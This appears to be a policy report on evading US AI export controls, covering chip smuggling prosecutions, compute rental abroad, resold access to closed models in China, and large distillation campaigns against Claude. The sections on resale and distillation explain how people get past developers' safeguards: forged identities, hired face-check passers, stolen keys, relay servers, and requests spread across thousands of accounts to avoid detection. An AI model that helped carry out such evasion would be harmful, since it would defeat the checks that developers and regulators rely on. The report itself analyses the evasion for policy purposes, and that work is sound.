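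Two other men have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods. Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, is charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Prosecutors say Yuan helped arrange an inspection of the missing chips and agreed that the inspectors should not mention China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing scheduled for 18 February 2026.

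### A front company in Thailand

A declared user in a third country can also hide the final recipient if chips can go to that country without a licence. Fox names Taiwan and Thailand as examples from the Gatekeeper investigation.

In a separate case also involving Thailand, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged Stanley Yi Zheng, a Chinese national, and two US citizens, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to smuggle goods and break export controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) alleges that they sought chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. The three had been in contact since May 2023, according to Information Age's *Trio arrested over Nvidia AI chip smuggling plot*.

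English, who claimed to represent a Thai company, allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million in October 2023. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* reports that 600 of them contained chips that need a licence for export to China. English signed certifications that the equipment was not intended for China or any other country under heightened restrictions.

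The $170 million order appears to have failed. Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the would-be smugglers had not passed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and its statement covers only its own supplies. Still, the public allegations describe an attempt to obtain chips and don't establish that any reached China. All three men were in custody in March 2026, and the charges remain allegations.

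*AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a note by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, identifies third-country intermediaries and front companies as the common feature of the recent prosecutions. Hsu's first order doesn't quite fit, since the user he named to Lenovo was American. Country-based rules catch chains that run through third countries but miss those where the named user is American. The Commerce Department has since moved against some transit routes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries will need licences, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

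### Insiders at the seller

Hsu deceived his supplier from outside, but in the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that senior people at the supplier ran the deception themselves.

In that case, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes Liaw as a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer, and Chang as a general manager in its Taiwan office. The manufacturer is Super Micro, and Sun was an outside broker. Each man faced three conspiracy counts: one for violating the Export Control Reform Act, one for smuggling goods and one for defrauding the United States.

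Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents listed Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged non-working replicas of the servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors.

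According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. News reports usually describe the full $2.5 billion worth as diverted. Prosecutors do allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, so the true figure could be much closer to $2.5 billion.

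If the allegations are right, Super Micro's compliance staff saw Company-1 and its paperwork when they reviewed the orders, while Liaw, the company's senior vice president, knew who the customers were. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, prosecutors say that Liaw pressed colleagues who had raised concerns about suspicious purchases to "speed up their compliance review". Even thorough customer checks may fail if the person pushing the sale can pressure the people doing them. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating.

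Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who is a fugitive. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial is scheduled for March 2027, four months later than first planned.

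### A cloud company behind the buyer

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment. It adds a defendant, Shuwei Shao, and links the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power and is not a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the alleged diversion as partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers".

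Shao is the chief executive and owner of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that he helped finance purchases of Super Micro servers and coordinated their shipment to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports allegations that he used his own companies to conceal that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. If so, Megaspeed was both a hidden buyer and an intermediary for someone else. A supplier that traced the orders past Shao's companies would have found Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud business, and would still have had to find out whom it was buying for.

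Super Micro became suspicious of Megaspeed and put a compliance hold on it in about late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. The article takes this account from the indictment, but it was produced with AI tools and warrants some care. If the account is accurate, the hold kept Megaspeed's name off orders but did not stop the attempt to supply it.

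Gulf News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible diversion and that Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in June 2025. Commerce has reportedly halted its inquiry, while the Justice Department says it is conducting a criminal investigation.

Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is investigating internally. The week before the new indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to look further. Prosecutors describe a company that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" but also helps with diversion. Such diversion is hard to detect from purchase records because a cloud company has ordinary reasons to order thousands of servers and serve customers its suppliers never meet. Shao is not in US custody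 and is probably in China.

The Megaspeed allegations extend the Super Micro prosecution, so adding a separate sum for them to the $2.5 billion could count the same servers twice.

### How much computing power gets through?

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power smuggled into China through 2025 equaled that of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a median estimate of 660,000. Epoch AI had to infer this total because nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips.

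The cases account for only part of Epoch's median estimate. Gatekeeper involved around 7,000 chips, including those the network failed to export, or about 1 per cent of the median. Hsu paid roughly $23,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 110,000 chips, a sixth of the median, and the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China within a few weeks would buy about 22,000. This conversion is crude because Company-1 was buying whole servers, which cost more than bare boards, and because newer chips deliver more computing power for the money.

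If Epoch's median is about right, most of the smuggled computing power went through schemes that these prosecutions don't cover. Prosecutors may still uncover some of them. In October 2026 the Justice Department accused a Californian man of smuggling servers in a scheme worth about $300 million, as Viviani (2026) reported in *$300 million smuggling ring sent computer chips to China, DOJ alleges*. But the gap could also mean that Epoch's estimate is too high.

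Quantity matters because users' needs vary widely. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the hundreds of thousands of chips that a leading developer needs for training. He thought the smaller quantities they can supply could still be useful to research institutions or to military users running simulations. Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense. Its argument about data centres is reasonable for a few thousand chips from assorted sellers, but less convincing for Company-1, which bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from one manufacturer.

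### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips that never enter China, by renting time on servers that a Chilean company owns and keeps in Santiago. The Chinese company gets much of what smuggled servers would provide, but nobody has moved a server to a forbidden place or lied about who owns it.

Before BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, such chains were generally lawful, with some exceptions. Alvarez & Marsal note BIS's position that a provider may need a licence if it has reason to know that its chips will train AI models for companies from China and certain other countries. A Chinese group that bought the servers through a foreign subsidiary, instead of renting them, was already subject to the licence requirement based on the buyer's ultimate parent.

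A supplier might find it hard to tell a lawful rental from a diversion. In both, a company in a third country orders far more servers than its own business needs, and most of the money comes from China. The two differ in where the servers are and whether the buyer told the truth. Rental also leaves the authorities with more options, because the data centre can cut the customer off, whereas they cannot recall a server that is already in Shenzhen.

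A figure for smuggled chips does not measure how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. When reports say that a Chinese developer "used" banned chips, the developer may have obtained smuggled chips or rented computing power abroad, which does not involve smuggling.

### Which lessons apply to model weights?

The corporate side of these schemes would work much the same way for model weights. Suppose Alder had developed a closed model and licensed the weights to Kestrel for use in its own data centre. Alder would see the same young company, plausible director and local bank transfer. Kestrel could still be acting for a group in Shenzhen, and an insider at Alder could push the deal past the compliance staff. The ownership test in the AI Diffusion Rule would have given buyers a reason to use this kind of front.

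Moving model weights takes almost none of the physical work of moving servers. Moving $510 million worth of servers requires warehouses and freight companies, whose employees might notice something or talk. A tip about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse led agents to the Gatekeeper shipments. But the weights of even a very large model take up only a few terabytes, which fit on a single hard drive, and Kestrel could send them over an ordinary internet connection.

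Copying makes a bigger difference. When Company-1's servers allegedly went to China, they left its warehouse, so somebody needed replicas to show the inspectors. If Kestrel copied Alder's weights, its own copy would still be running in the data centre, and an inspector who visited would find everything in order. Weights also have no serial number linking each copy to a customer. A developer could try to build a different mark into each customer's version, but it would have to obtain a stray copy to read the mark, and further training might damage the mark.

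A smuggler who wants twice as much computing power has to buy and move twice as many chips, and each new order is another chance to get caught, whereas someone who wants to supply model weights to ten barred recipients needs to obtain them only once. Controls on chips can therefore do some good even if they stop only a fraction of shipments, but a control on weights that fails once for a given model has largely failed for that model.

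Two facts help those trying to control model weights. The recipient still needs chips to run them, so hardware restrictions limit what a leaked model can do and how many users it can serve. Closed weights also have no worldwide network of resellers, as chips do. Developers generally keep them in-house or with a few large cloud companies, and can know every authorised holder. A barred recipient would have trouble finding a reseller, so theft or a corrupt employee is probably a more likely route than a chain of front companies.

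## How is access to hosted models resold to barred users?

In China, a network of resellers sells access to closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT to people and companies that American developers refuse to serve, for well below the official price. No similar network exists for closed weights. Reselling access has left more evidence than any other form of evasion involving AI models themselves, though the quality of that evidence varies. Journalists have described how the resellers work, and academic researchers have tested what several of them supply. No court has tested the largest numbers, which come from Anthropic. It can see its own traffic, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

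### Who sells and who buys

American developers try to keep out users in China by blocking Chinese internet addresses and asking for a foreign phone number, a payment card and sometimes a live face check. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian describes a resale market in which different businesses specialise in getting past different barriers (summarised in Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

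Account suppliers open accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Some use forged identity documents. If a developer requires a live check, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit somebody to pass it. The check confirms that a real person opened the account, but not who will use it. Other accounts belong to honest customers who don't know their access is being resold. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes resellers using stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account.

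Relay operators connect the accounts to customers through servers that the trade calls "transfer stations". These servers pass each request to the developer through one of the accounts and send back the answer. The developer sees only a request from an account registered in, say, Japan.

Retailers buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals for yuan. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to American models. Resellers like these advertise openly. Feldman calls the trade illegal, but under BIS's long-standing reading of the EAR, much of it is only a breach of contract unless the seller also uses stolen cards or false identities.

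Many buyers want the models for ordinary work; Uren lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. But one relay can serve very different customers. In September Anthropic described an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory that wanted to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could have helped someone weaken or strengthen a virus, and Anthropic's filters did not block the drafting. In another case, a Chinese app studio used resold access to chat with at least 25,000 people through more than 4,700 fake dating profiles during two weeks in April 2026.

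### Why resold access is cheap

Chinese buyers of American AI pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, according to Uren.

Part of the discount comes from sharing subscriptions. Developers sell monthly plans at a flat fee with a usage limit, and a heavy user can pay much less per answer on a plan than by paying for each request. Suppose a $200 plan allows usage that would cost $1,000 if paid for by request. A reseller who splits the plan equally among ten customers and charges each $30 makes a profit of $100. Each customer gets $100 worth of usage at a 70 per cent discount.

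Resellers also collect the free credits that developers give to new accounts, and they use stolen cards and keys, which cost them little. The developer or the victim of the theft pays for the access.

Some relay operators charge customers for access and also save the requests and answers that pass through their servers, then sell the logs to Chinese model developers as training data. Customers often don't know about these sales.

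A reseller can also charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. To the customer, this may look just like a bargain.

### Why distillation takes so many accounts

There is a market for the logs because developers can use them for distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The accusations against Chinese companies are that they secretly distilled other developers' models on a large scale.

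Developers can also use the teacher model to grade answers against set criteria, as DeepSeek did with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). They can then use the grades in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and is trained to favour those that score well.

Distillers especially want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes a test in which Anthropic distilled Claude Opus 4.8. A student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Anthropic now gives customers only a summary, and several laboratories have worked hard to extract the full text.

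Chinese laboratories need many accounts for this, partly because Anthropic may close any of them at any time. Volume also attracts attention. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill stand out.

Spreading requests across many accounts makes each account look more normal. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That is roughly 850 per account, which is heavy use but plausible for a company running automated programming tools. Moonshot AI allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so most of the accounts would have looked like light users.

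Resellers can supply ready-made accounts, and their other customers' requests help hide those of barred users. Anthropic reported in February that a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so adding up the accounts reported for each laboratory may count some of them twice.

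### The campaigns Anthropic has counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Daily average, September figures |
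|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | |
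| SenseTime | not named | no total | |

The September totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives the average number of requests per day. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high.

An earlier figure for Alibaba is still cited. Uren reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to US lawmakers, counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures should not be added.

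The totals also include exchanges that never became training examples. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude as an engineering assistant to help build its model-training systems. Zhipu used most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic can't, however, count material that a laboratory buys second-hand. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A laboratory that buys these transcripts gets much of the benefit of access without sending Claude any requests, and banning accounts doesn't remove the copies already sold.

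Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions. It has described the kinds of evidence behind them, such as technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. All seven campaigns targeted generally available models, and Anthropic saw no attempts to target Mythos.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimates from early evidence that new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of extracted reasoning. According to 许, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an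 attack, and had turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

A reduction of this size is plausible because Anthropic changed what the model reveals as well as who can use it. But the company can only measure the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction is smaller if some laboratories have found a method it doesn't know about.

### Accusations from other developers and the US government

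OpenAI began drawing attention to the practice in early 2025, before Anthropic did, and Google published a report on distillation attacks in early 2026. According to Uren, all three companies said in February that Chinese firms were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic's disclosures are by far the most detailed, which is one reason the evidence is mostly about Claude.

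The US government took up the accusation in April. A White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, according to a Financial Times report quoted by PC Gamer. In a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, TechRadar reported.

The most detailed official statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. It alleges that six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

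Besides transfer stations, the agencies' advisory describes requests that reach American models through cloud companies and through aggregators, which offer many developers' models in one place and hide details about the user. Some firms also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, apparently to save money.

Five of the six firms also appear in Anthropic's September list. StepFun is named only by the agencies, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only by Anthropic. The overlap supports the accusations, but the lists are probably not independent. Anthropic had been sharing technical evidence with the authorities since at least February, and the agencies may have based some of their findings on it.

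### Subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese group wouldn't need a reseller if its Singapore subsidiary could open an account in its own name. The subsidiary could answer nearly all of the provider's questions truthfully, since it has a local registration, a local bank account and real staff. It could then share the account with its parent or send over the outputs.

In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route, at least on paper, by refusing to serve any company in which owners from unsupported regions, such as China, hold a majority stake, wherever the company operates. It cites national security as its reason for refusing Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The rule resembles the ownership tests in the US chip controls, but it is only a term of service.

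A majority-ownership test is easy to state but is an imperfect measure of control. It bars a Singaporean firm whose Chinese majority owner takes no part in running it and, if used alone, allows a firm in which a Chinese group holds 45 per cent and picks the managers. The test also fails if the developer doesn't know who owns the firm.

In one apparent example, Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a relay service through a shell company with no obvious or disclosed connection to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training. That may well be right, though the hidden ownership is stronger evidence for it than the choice of models. The choice of models is weak evidence because a business that sells blocked models has less reason to offer ones its customers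 can get elsewhere.

The US government could have added a legal restriction on some of these companies. According to Uren, Reuters reported in mid-June 2026 that the Commerce Department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Listing the companies would still not have settled whether hosted access is an export.

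### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

The best independent evidence on resold access comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit by security researchers of what they call shadow APIs. These services use their own accounts to resell closed models in restricted regions and don't disclose how they get access.

The researchers found these shadow services through academic papers, whose authors often publish their code. In papers from two major 2024 conferences, they identified 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which connected to a shadow service. They then searched for other code that used the same web addresses, repeating the search until they found nothing new. They found 17 services and 187 papers in total, and 116 of the papers had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where access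 to some closed models is restricted. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

The researchers tested three popular services in depth. They bought access to eight models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families on each service, then put the same questions to these 24 products and the official versions, averaging three runs. The results varied widely. One service's scores in mathematics and science were, on average, within about three percentage points of the official models' scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about 37 per cent of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly on each of the three services, compared with 84 per cent for the official version.

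Poor answers alone don't show that a seller swapped the model, so the researchers also used fingerprinting. They sent each product a fixed set of queries and compared its responses with those of known models. They first tried this on six products of their own, some running the advertised model and some deliberately running another, and the method was right 96 per cent of the time. Of the 24 resold products, 11 failed the test.

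Of the 18 products sold as American models, 15 appear to have been American models of some kind, so this result does not show that almost half of resold access is fake. In four of the 11 failures, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same American developer. Another four were DeepSeek products, which are not evidence about access to American models. The other three were sold as GPT but matched a small open Chinese model.

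Sales figures therefore overstate how much access barred users get, but on this evidence not enormously. The audit covered three of the 17 services, did not include Claude, and counted each product equally, however many people used it. Fingerprints can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services despite very poor exam results, which Zhang and colleagues could not explain.

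Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judges to be probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. If the account is accurate, these customers used Claude without asking for it or knowing they were using it, and counting sales of American models would not reveal them.

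### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. PC Gamer reports that its embassy in Washington called the White House claims "pure slander", and TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson calling the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". The spokesperson's quoted remark doesn't mention any particular campaign or count, and the article includes no reply from the six companies.

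People who accept the facts can still disagree about how serious they are. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed Anthropic's February accusation within a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using a stolen card is plainly fraud. A laboratory that pays for its accounts and trains on the answers has broken the developer's terms, but every large developer also trains on answers from its own models.

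The bigger dispute is over how much distillation matters to Chinese AI. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' development strategy. In February Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports export controls on chips, and critics cite strong Chinese models as proof that those controls don't work.

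The laboratories' behaviour suggests that they consider distillation valuable. They maintained thousands of disposable accounts for it, and when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also says that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected.

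The disclosures do not show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, and EconoTimes points out that they do not measure its role in Chinese AI as a whole. EconoTimes also cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which 41 per cent of the 2025 sample worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. China has plenty of researchers who can improve models without copying. A student model also has to be fairly capable before it can learn much from a teacher, and building it takes chips, engineers and trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The quantities in the accusations also vary enormously. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could have helped with particular skills, but they are unlikely to explain a whole model.

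A direct test would train the same model with and without the distilled data. Anthropic's programming comparison is similar, but both of its student models learned from Claude. The student trained on full reasoning scored 8.6 percentage points higher than the one trained on summaries, but the comparison doesn't show how a student trained on neither would have scored.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted in April that companies relying on distillation would find it a fragile foundation as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's new safeguards might provide a rough test of that prediction. If he is right and the safeguards work as well as Anthropic believes, the accused laboratories should fall further behind during 2027. But the result will be hard to interpret. Zhipu has already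 responded to stronger safeguards on one Claude model by switching to an older one and to another American company's model. BIS also tightened the rules on rented chips a month after Anthropic announced its safeguards, so either could explain a slowdown.

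## What changes when the intermediary is a foundation or cooperative?

Anthropic refuses companies with a Chinese majority owner, and the US chip rules take into account where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Both checks are designed for customers that have owners. A foundation has no owners. A founder gives it money or property for a stated purpose, and a board then runs it. A cooperative's members own it, but each usually has one vote regardless of size, so there may be no majority owner.

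There appears to be no public case of a foundation or cooperative passing a restricted AI model to a barred recipient. The intermediaries in the chip prosecutions were ordinary companies. The risk is an inference, mostly from financial sanctions, where people and organisations have used foundations to hide what they control.

Foundations are subject to export controls like any other organization. A foundation in Geneva that buys American AI servers needs a licence to send them to a firm on the Entity List. Its legal form matters earlier, when the supplier checks it as a new customer and finds that it has no owner.

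### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions generally covered a listed firm and its branches, even those that traded under another name, but not a separate company that the firm owned, unless BIS listed that company too. BIS wrote in *Expansion of End-User Controls* (Federal Register, 2025) that listed firms could avoid the restrictions by creating new companies, and that it had spent a lot of effort finding and listing these companies one at a time.

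BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign entity in which one or more listed firms own at least 50 per cent. BIS took the threshold from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs financial sanctions.

If a listed firm owns 50 per cent of company A, and A owns 50 per cent of company B, the rule covers both companies. It covers A because a listed firm owns half of it, and it then treats A like a listed firm when applied to B. The listed firm's indirect stake in B is only 25 per cent, but the rule applies to each link separately instead of multiplying the stakes. If the listed firm owned 49 per cent of A, the rule would cover neither company.

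The rule also adds listed owners' stakes together. In BIS's example, one listed firm owns 35 per cent of a company and another owns 15 per cent, for a total of exactly 50. The company then faces the stricter of the two owners' restrictions, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake.

The rule can cover a cooperative because it adds listed firms' stakes together. In a cooperative with twenty equal members, each holds 5 per cent. If eleven of them are listed firms, or companies at least half owned by listed firms, their combined stake is 55 per cent and the rule covers the cooperative. With nine such members, the total is 45 per cent and the rule doesn't apply. A member in which a listed firm holds 40 per cent adds nothing to the total, rather than 40 per cent of its 5 per cent stake.

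The rule is based on ownership, which isn't always clear in a cooperative. Members with one vote each may have paid in very different amounts, so eleven members could hold 55 per cent of the votes and 10 per cent of the capital. A supplier could reasonably argue for using either figure as their combined ownership.

Under an ownership test, a foundation counts as zero percent owned by a listed firm, even if that firm set it up, pays all its bills and picks its whole board. BIS partly anticipated this problem by telling exporters to treat a significant minority stake, shared board members or other evidence of control as a warning sign. But the seller then only has to investigate, and can go ahead without a licence if it gets a satisfactory answer. BIS can also add a foundation to the Entity List by name, regardless of ownership, but officials first have to know about it.

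### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The rule was therefore not in force in early December 2026. A separate company that a listed firm owns is again outside the Entity List restrictions unless BIS names it. The suspension doesn't affect the licence requirement for chips going to companies with a Chinese parent, which is a different rule.

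BIS gave no reason for the extension, but it looks like part of a trade bargain. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the truce between the two governments. On the day the first suspension was due to end, China announced that it would keep suspending its own export controls on 16 US entities for two months from 10 November. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the commerce ministry said it was implementing what the two sides had agreed in their latest trade talks. The US and Chinese suspensions expire at almost the same time. If this reading is right, whether the US rule returns in January depends more on those talks than on how well it would catch evasion.

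If the rule returned, the government list that exporters check customers against would no longer name every restricted company. Exporters would have to find out who owns each customer, and BIS could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. BIS predicted that the main change would produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year, but most of the work would be in checking customers that turn out to need no licence. BIS replied that companies should already be doing these checks for Treasury sanctions, which is fair for a bank but perhaps less so for a small reseller of servers.

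### Testing for control

OFAC's 50 per cent rule also tests ownership, not control, so a person under sanctions can escape it by giving property away only on paper. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) tells companies to look beyond the paperwork and ask whether the former owner still has an interest.

Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire whom the United States sanctioned in December 2022, transferred Sentimare, a Cypriot company he ultimately owned, to four foundations in Liechtenstein. Each foundation's only beneficiary was one of his four young children. A search for Potanin's shareholding would have found nothing. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and stopped the foundations' money from passing through American financial institutions. In June 2024, the United States sanctioned the company and all four foundations on the ground that he controlled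 them. This is about the closest public example of using a foundation to evade export controls, although it concerns money rather than technology.

OFAC's warning signs include a transfer at a price no unrelated buyer would have agreed to, a new owner with no experience of the business, and a structure with more layers than any legitimate purpose explains. They also include a transfer just before or after sanctions, and vague answers about what the old owner still does. OFAC says no sign is decisive, alone or in combination.

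Suppose a new Geneva foundation asks Alder, the hypothetical Californian company, to license the weights of a closed model. A foundation has no owners, so Alder could apply the test by asking who appoints and dismisses the board, who pays the running costs, whose consent the board needs for large decisions, and who gets the assets if the foundation closes. If a Shenzhen group appoints four of the seven board members and supplies 90 per cent of the budget, it very probably controls the foundation, even if the charter says the foundation is independent.

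A test of control can disagree with an ownership test in both directions:

| Customer | Stake that the Affiliates Rule would count | Would the rule cover it? | Do listed firms control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B, in the chain through A | 50 per cent | Yes | Perhaps not, if B's other owner runs it |
| Cooperative with 11 of 20 members listed or covered | 55 per cent | Yes | Only if the 11 act together |
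| Cooperative with 9 such members | 45 per cent | No | Possibly, if few of the others vote |
| Foundation that a listed firm funds and directs | 0 per cent | No | Yes |

Control is a better guide than ownership to who will end up with the goods, but it is much harder to establish. Shareholdings are expressed as numbers and, in many countries, listed in a public register. A veto may be set out in a private agreement, and a donor's influence may not be in writing at all. Automated searches of corporate filings can help expose concealed owners, and Avellar and Grunewald rate customer checks of this kind as moderately effective, but foundations have no shareholders for these searches to find.

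It is also hard to know when a supplier has done enough. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a law firm's note, describes three OFAC cases from 2025. OFAC imposed a penalty of about $216 million on GVA Capital, a venture capital firm, for managing the investments of Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian. IPI Partners, a private equity firm, settled for about $11.5 million over money that came from him. A lawyer who had managed a trust connected to a sanctioned Russian settled for about $1.1 million.

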